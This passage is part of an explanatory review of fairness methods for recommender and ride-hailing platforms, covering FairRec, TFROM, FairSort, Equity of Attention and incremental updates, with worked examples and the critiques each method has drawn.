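At full MMS, the guarantee that Patro and colleagues liken to a minimum wage is almost the same as equal exposure, which they reject as too harsh. Google Local's 11,172 customers have 20 slots each, or 223,440 in total. Giving each of the 855 businesses its MMS of 261 showings takes up 223,155 slots, or 99.9% of the total, and leaves only 285 for rewarding popularity.

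At this setting, FairRec provides equal exposure with less loss to customers than the least-exposed-first policy. It can show each business to the people who like it best, which the other policy isn't designed to do. But Biswas and colleagues found that popular producers lose about as much exposure under either policy.

The comparison with a minimum wage works better at a lower alpha, which is roughly the share of all slots that the guarantee takes up. At an alpha of 0.5, the minimum is 130 showings, and about half the slots are still open to competition. Nearly all businesses reached that minimum in the rating-and-distance test.

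Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, measured how much such guarantees reduced average utility, using film ratings, Amazon reviews and synthetic data. When each customer got one recommendation, the full guarantee had almost no effect. With ten, it lowered average utility by 15% to 25%. The Amazon and synthetic data had as many customers as producers, so the full guarantee with ten recommendations meant exactly equal exposure. Half the guarantee lowered utility much less, with an average of 0.95 on a smaller Amazon sample with ten recommendations.

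They attribute the difference to how much customers' tastes vary. If customers have different favourites, a platform can usually find enough people for whom a given producer is nearly the best choice. Longer lists have to include products that customers like less, and if many customers prefer the same few producers, each extra slot adds to the loss. The one-slot result is less impressive for films, because 943 users with one slot each can't see all 1,680 films. If the test used the full data, the largest minimum exposure that could be guaranteed to every film was zero.

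The same rounding problem affects FairRec on Last.fm, where 37,840 slots for 17,632 artists give an MMS of 2. At any alpha from 0.1 to 0.4, the guarantee rounds down to zero and the lists are identical to top-20 lists. Under the 2022 theorem, every producer gets at least one showing at any alpha above zero, but that is wrong when the guarantee rounds to zero. The guarantee is one showing for alphas from 0.5 to 0.9, and rises to two only at about 0.94 or more. Even two showings among 1,892 listeners would hardly support a musician, so a platform should consider the number of showings as well as alpha.

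### Position on the page and live requests

FairRec counts the twentieth place on a list as equal to the first. *TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the value of each place by the base-2 logarithm of its rank plus one. Second place then counts for 63% of first place, and twentieth for 23%. In the four-customer example at full MMS, sorting each list by relevance would always put c and d second. They would get 37% less attention than a and b, although all four products are shown twice.

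TFROM gives each provider a target share of this weighted exposure, based on either the number of its items or their total relevance. It fills the first place on everyone's list, then the second, and so on. At each place, a customer gets her best remaining item from a provider that is still within its target. If no item qualifies, the place stays empty until the end, when TFROM fills it with an item from the least exposed provider. Unlike FairRec, which sets a minimum exposure, TFROM uses its target mainly as a cap.

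Wu and colleagues tested TFROM and FairRec on airline tickets, Google Local and Amazon reviews. TFROM usually reduced the quality of customers' lists by less than 10%. FairRec did poorly on fairness to providers with several items. Patro and colleagues had expected that treating each product fairly would also make the results fair to such providers. One reason it did not may be that FairRec ignores the position of products in the lists.

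FairRec also requires the full list of customers in advance. This suits a batch of promotional emails, but customers of a live service arrive one at a time. Patro and colleagues suggest running FairRec on whoever is active at a given moment. On Google Local, though, a batch would need at least 43 customers before the algorithm could guarantee that each business is shown at least once. TFROM has an online version that keeps running totals and recalculates the targets at every request. It fills any empty places with the customer's own favourites, so that correcting past imbalances doesn't make any single customer's recommendations too much worse.

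*FairSort* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that this still left some customers with poor lists. In a simulation of 38,140 requests for airline tickets, 43% of TFROM's lists fell below 90% of the best possible quality when targets depended on relevance, and 189 fell below 60%. Their method, FairSort, raises the scores of items from underexposed providers and lowers those of overexposed ones. For each customer, it searches for the strongest adjustment that keeps the list above a minimum quality. None of its lists in that simulation fell below 90%.

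They also report that FairRec lost a lot of quality on short lists and gave unstable results. Rounding could explain some of the instability. Their Amazon data had 1,851 users and 7,538 items, so at full MMS the guarantee would fill 51% of the slots on lists of eight but 90% on lists of nine.

A drawback of FairSort's minimum is that few lists end up far above it, because the method keeps adjusting a list until its quality is close to the minimum. In a simulation of 33,350 requests on Google Local, more than 99% of FairSort's lists had between 85% and 90% of the best possible quality, and only 83 had more than 90%. TFROM left 70% of its lists below 85%, but about 1,500 were above 90%.

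## Sharing attention and income over time

When customers arrive one at a time, a platform can make up for an unequal result with a different one later. Researchers call this amortized fairness because they judge the platform on a series of rankings or matches instead of on each one.

Chakraborty, Biega and colleagues (2017) proposed the idea for sites such as Uber and Airbnb in *Fair Sharing for Sharing Economy Platforms*, a four-page position paper with no experiments. Always picking the highest-rated provider could leave the others without work, but giving providers jobs in turn could send a hatchback to someone who ordered an SUV.

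They therefore preferred to compare what each provider has earned with what she deserved to earn. Her deserved benefit is what she would have made from every request on the platform, with each request scaled by how well she suited the customer. A hatchback driver's deserved benefit doesn't grow when a passenger asks for an SUV, and nobody's grows while she is logged out. Her priority is then

1 − (actual benefit ÷ deserved benefit)

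A driver who has earned 40 of the 100 euros they deserve has a priority of 0.6, ahead of one who has earned 80 of 100 (a priority of 0.2). The formula comes from methods for sharing a processor or a network connection among competing tasks. The platform should pick someone with both high priority and high relevance, but the paper gives no rule for balancing the two.

### Attention in proportion to relevance

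Biega, Gummadi and Weikum supplied such a rule the next year in *Equity of Attention* (2018). In each ranking, they scale the producers' relevance scores to add up to 1, and do the same with the attention that each place on the page receives. Over a series of rankings, producer i accumulates attention A(i) and relevance R(i). The series is fair if the ratio of A(i) to R(i) is the same for everyone, and its unfairness is

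sum over all producers of |A(i) − R(i)|

Suppose two hosts have relevance scores of 0.52 and 0.48, and the top place gets all the attention. After two searches with the same order, the first host has received 2 units of attention and deserved 1.04, while the second has received none and deserved 0.96. Unfairness is the sum of the two gaps, 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92. If the platform swaps the hosts for the second search, each receives 1 unit and unfairness falls to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. After 25 searches, the first host would have led 13 times and the second 12 times, and unfairness would be zero.

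At every search, the method uses the totals so far to choose the order that minimises unfairness while keeping ranking quality above a floor. Quality is the sum of (2^relevance − 1) ÷ log₂(place + 1) over the top places, divided by the same sum for the original order. If only the first place counts, putting the second host there gives a quality of (2^0.48 − 1) ÷ (2^0.52 − 1), or about 0.91. A floor of 0.90 permits this swap, but with a floor of 0.95 the second host never ranks first, however many searches go by.

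Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston (3,944), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), using guests' ratings as relevance scores. They repeated one search 20,000 times, assuming that the first place got all the attention. When the order never changed, unfairness grew steadily. With no quality floor, the method limited unfairness and brought it close to zero each time every listing had taken a turn in first place. Airbnb ratings are bunched near the top of the scale, so giving attention in proportion to relevance meant almost equal turns, about five per listing in Boston.

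The method did even better when the team cycled through seven rankings based on different ratings, such as cleanliness and location. The top listings differed between rankings, and there were many ties at the top. Even a floor of 1, which only allows swaps between tied listings, worked very well.

However, the method sometimes stopped helping when there was a floor and the same search was repeated. To save computing time, the software considered only 100 listings per search, choosing the most relevant and those furthest below the attention they deserved. Once the better-rated listings had received their share of attention, the ones furthest behind were all rated too low to pass the floor. The software then went back to the original order, and unfairness grew as fast as it would have without the method. In one Boston run, this lasted until around the 17,000th search, when some better-rated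 listings had fallen far enough behind to be considered again.

That failure comes mostly from the shortcut. When only the first place counts, the platform could simply pick the most underserved listing that passes the floor. But nothing helps a listing that can never pass the floor. In artificial data where relevance fell exponentially with rank, a floor of 0.5 or higher ruled out every change.

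### Objections to the relevance standard

*Equity of Attention* assumes that the platform's scores are proportional to true relevance, so it is open to the objection from Biswas and colleagues, including Gummadi, that the scores may already favour popular producers. As a partial answer, the 2018 paper suggests that a platform that suspects a bias it can't correct can give every producer equal attention, which amounts to setting all the relevance scores equal. But then every order counts as perfect, and the quality floor no longer protects customers. If the platform keeps the original scores for the floor, the suspected bias returns. FairRec is also partly affected, since it still uses the scores to decide which customers see which producer. The dispute matters little for Airbnb, because the ratings are so similar, but much more where the scores differ widely.

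In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021), Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues raised a different objection, proving that allocating attention in proportion to relevance can leave users worse off while also making exposure more unequal. In the cases they constructed, strictly enforcing this rule can reduce users' total utility by about a sixth.

For example, suppose ten users value item a at 0.6 and item b at 0.4, ten others value only b, at 1, and each user sees one item. If all users see their favourite, each item gets 10 views and total utility is 16. The relevance scores add up to 6 for a and 14 for b, so proportional sharing requires 6 views for a and 14 for b. Four users who prefer a must then see b instead, which lowers total utility to 15.2.

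A defender of proportional sharing could reply that b deserves more views because more people want it, and that the standard was never meant to give equal exposure. The quality floor also limits the harm. Showing b to someone who prefers a has a quality of 0.62, so a floor above that would rule it out. The proof applies to a version of the standard that weighs unfairness against users' total utility and has no floor for each ranking.

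Do and colleagues propose maximising a sum of everyone's utility with diminishing returns, so that an extra view counts for more when it goes to a producer who has few. In tests on Last.fm data, their method served the worst-off users about as well as FairRec did and gave users more total utility. It also beat proportional sharing on both users' utility and equality of exposure. However, the ranking of methods depended partly on how inequality was measured. A method that aimed directly at equal exposure did best when the standard deviation was used instead of the Gini index.

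Biega later joined Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues in criticising the 2018 unfairness measure. In *What's in a Query* (2025), they point out that a sum over all producers can hide a few who do very badly, so they minimise the largest gap instead. On data about doctors, this cut the largest gap by 70%, compared with 28% for the 2018 method, although on another dataset the two did equally well. The 2018 method remained better at reducing the sum.

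Balagopalan and colleagues also object that attention is not always welcome. Suppose two equally relevant dentists each rank first once, one in a search for the best dentists and the other in a search for the worst. Under the 2018 measure, this is perfectly fair. They instead count attention from negative searches as a loss, and found that ignoring this often made rankings look fairer than they were, especially between groups.

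Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) make the broadest criticism in *Fair ranking*, a review whose writers include two of Gummadi's co-authors, Patro and Meike Zehlike. Exposure is only a stand-in for what producers want. An employer who discriminates can see a candidate's profile and still reject her, and a restaurant gains little from being shown when few people want to eat. Early views also bring clicks and reviews that raise later scores, so a platform that makes up for a new seller's missing exposure months later may not undo the harm, even if the total exposure is the same.

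The review also warns that producers will adapt to the rules. If the second host in the example above listed her flat twice, proportional sharing would raise her share of attention from 48% to 65%. *Equity of Attention* allows a platform to add up scores by owner instead of by listing. However, it notes that bigger organisations would then get more exposure, and leaves policymakers to decide whether that is fair.

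Two papers from 2026 address the complaint about exposure. *Beyond Exposure* replaces exposure with income, because the same exposure can earn different amounts for different items. *Equity vs. Equality* lets the platform assign one value to being seen and another to being bought, and compares the total with what each provider needs. This reduces to the older exposure standard if being seen counts as 1, being bought counts as 0, and need is set equal to average relevance.

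### Equalizing drivers' incomes

Ride-hailing avoids some of these problems because the platform assigns the jobs, so a match leads directly to income. *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega, Gummadi and colleagues, 2019) used a month of 2016 data from a taxi app in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The app always sent the nearest available taxi. Half of the drivers shared only 28% of the income, while the top fifth earned 40% and the bottom tenth made almost nothing. Supply far exceeded demand, with only about 20% of the drivers' capacity in use.

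The team measured a driver's income as the distance she drove with passengers minus the distance she drove to reach them. They considered two standards, equal total income and equal income per hour of active time. They then replayed the month under different rules for assigning jobs.

The simplest rule lets the driver who has earned least so far choose first. The alternative solves an optimization problem in every round. It picks the matches that minimize a weighted sum of how far each driver's earnings are behind the highest earner's and how far each passenger is from her taxi. The weight sets the importance of each side. The table shows the results after 30 days, with inequality measured by a generalized entropy index that is zero when everyone earns the same.

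| Rule | Inequality of total income | Inequality of hourly income | Drivers' combined income | Median distance to passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver | 0.137 | 0.083 | (baseline) | 1.02 km |
| Lowest total income first | 0.001 | 0.066 | −41% | 3.93 km |
| Lowest hourly income first | 0.042 | 0.003 | −42% | 3.94 km |
| Optimization for total income, drivers only | 0.119 | 0.078 | +0.3% | 1.06 km |
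| Optimization for hourly income, drivers only | 0.369 | 0.453 | −3% | 1.33 km |
| Optimization for hourly income, both sides | 0.133 | 0.083 | +1% | 0.98 km |

Letting the lowest earner choose first almost eliminates inequality, but it sends drivers across the city. Their combined income falls by about two fifths, and passengers wait for taxis that are nearly four times as far away. Equal total income also penalises long hours, since someone who works twice as long earns the same total. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a platform should aim for equal hourly income.

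Optimizing only for drivers' hourly income made inequality more than five times worse. The formula sets the highest hourly rate any driver has reached as everyone's target, and drivers who earned a lot in a short time and then went offline made that target impossible to match. A single fare also raises the hourly average more for someone who has worked little than for someone who has worked for weeks. The software therefore favoured newcomers, and drivers who worked long hours earned almost nothing per hour. The team suggests comparing drivers only with those currently available.

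Giving equal weight to both sides beat the nearest-driver rule on every measure, but it reduced inequality of hourly income by less than 1%. Passengers gained slightly, but this doesn't show that fairness involves no tradeoff. The team attributes the gains to where drivers happened to end up, and passengers did slightly better still when the software ignored equality among drivers. None of the rules tested came close to equalizing hourly income without making passengers much worse off.

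The simulation also assumed that nobody declined a match and that each ride took a fixed time. The data didn't identify passengers, so the team could spread drivers' income over time but not passengers' waits. *HCRide* (2025) offers a standard that doesn't need identities. Under this standard, passengers in the same area during the same hour should have similar waits, but waits can differ between areas according to how many drivers there are for each request.

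Hourly income also depends on which hours are counted as work. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) recount in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that, until a Supreme Court case in 2021, UK minimum wage law treated Uber drivers as working only while they had a passenger. That definition would exclude about four fifths of drivers' active time in the Asian data.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this because cities remove driver identities from the trip records they publish. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) therefore simulates which trips in Chicago could have belonged to the same driver. This produces plausible workdays rather than records of what any driver earned. The reconstructed earnings jumped in early 2021 and then fluctuated, with a decline after adjusting for inflation.

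### Changing an algorithm in steps

A platform that shares exposure well can still disrupt producers' businesses when it updates its algorithm. In *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms*, Patro and colleagues simulated three kinds of update. On Amazon grocery reviews, they switched to a better statistical model and, separately, added a year of data. On Google Local, they started dividing a business's rating by its distance from the customer.

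Making the change all at once moved exposure by more than 100% for 84% of products with the new model, 69% with the new data and almost 99% of businesses with the distance rule. The paper describes these changes as gains or losses, but if the percentages were calculated in the usual way, they must be gains, because a producer can't lose more than all of its exposure. On Google Local, the old system used ratings alone and had no basis for showing different businesses to different people, so almost every business gained when distance began to count. A small number of businesses had severe losses. Each of the three updates moved between 78% and 98% of all exposure from some producers to others.

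The remedy spreads the change over ten periods. The platform forecasts the final distribution of exposure and sets targets that move a tenth of the way there in each period. Whenever a customer logs in, the software picks the ten items that keep exposure closest to the current target while still giving the customer a minimum utility under the new scores. That minimum is 10% of the best possible utility in the first period, 20% in the second, and so on.

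With this method, the largest step was 11% to 13% of the whole change, close to the ideal of 10%. Switching a few customers at a time, as software companies often do, made the largest step 16% to 21% and gave some customers much better recommendations than others. Gradually blending the old scores into the new ones was unreliable. In two of the three tests, at least 95% of the change came in one step, because a slight shift in the scores replaced most of the items in the top ten.

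The customers' guarantee is weak at first. On the Amazon data, the old recommendations already gave customers, on average, about 60% of the best possible utility under the new scores, and the guaranteed minimum doesn't exceed that until the sixth or seventh period. A variant that raises the minimum faster and needs no forecast improved recommendations sooner, but its largest step was 23% to 30% of the change. These results all assume that demand stays constant and that no producers join or leave.

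A slow update also delays the benefit to producers who stand to gain. On Google Local, it would protect a few dozen businesses from a sudden loss while making about 3,000 others wait for exposure they didn't get under the old algorithm. The method makes most sense when the producers losing exposure depend on the platform for their living, or when those gaining it could not cope with a sudden rush of customers.
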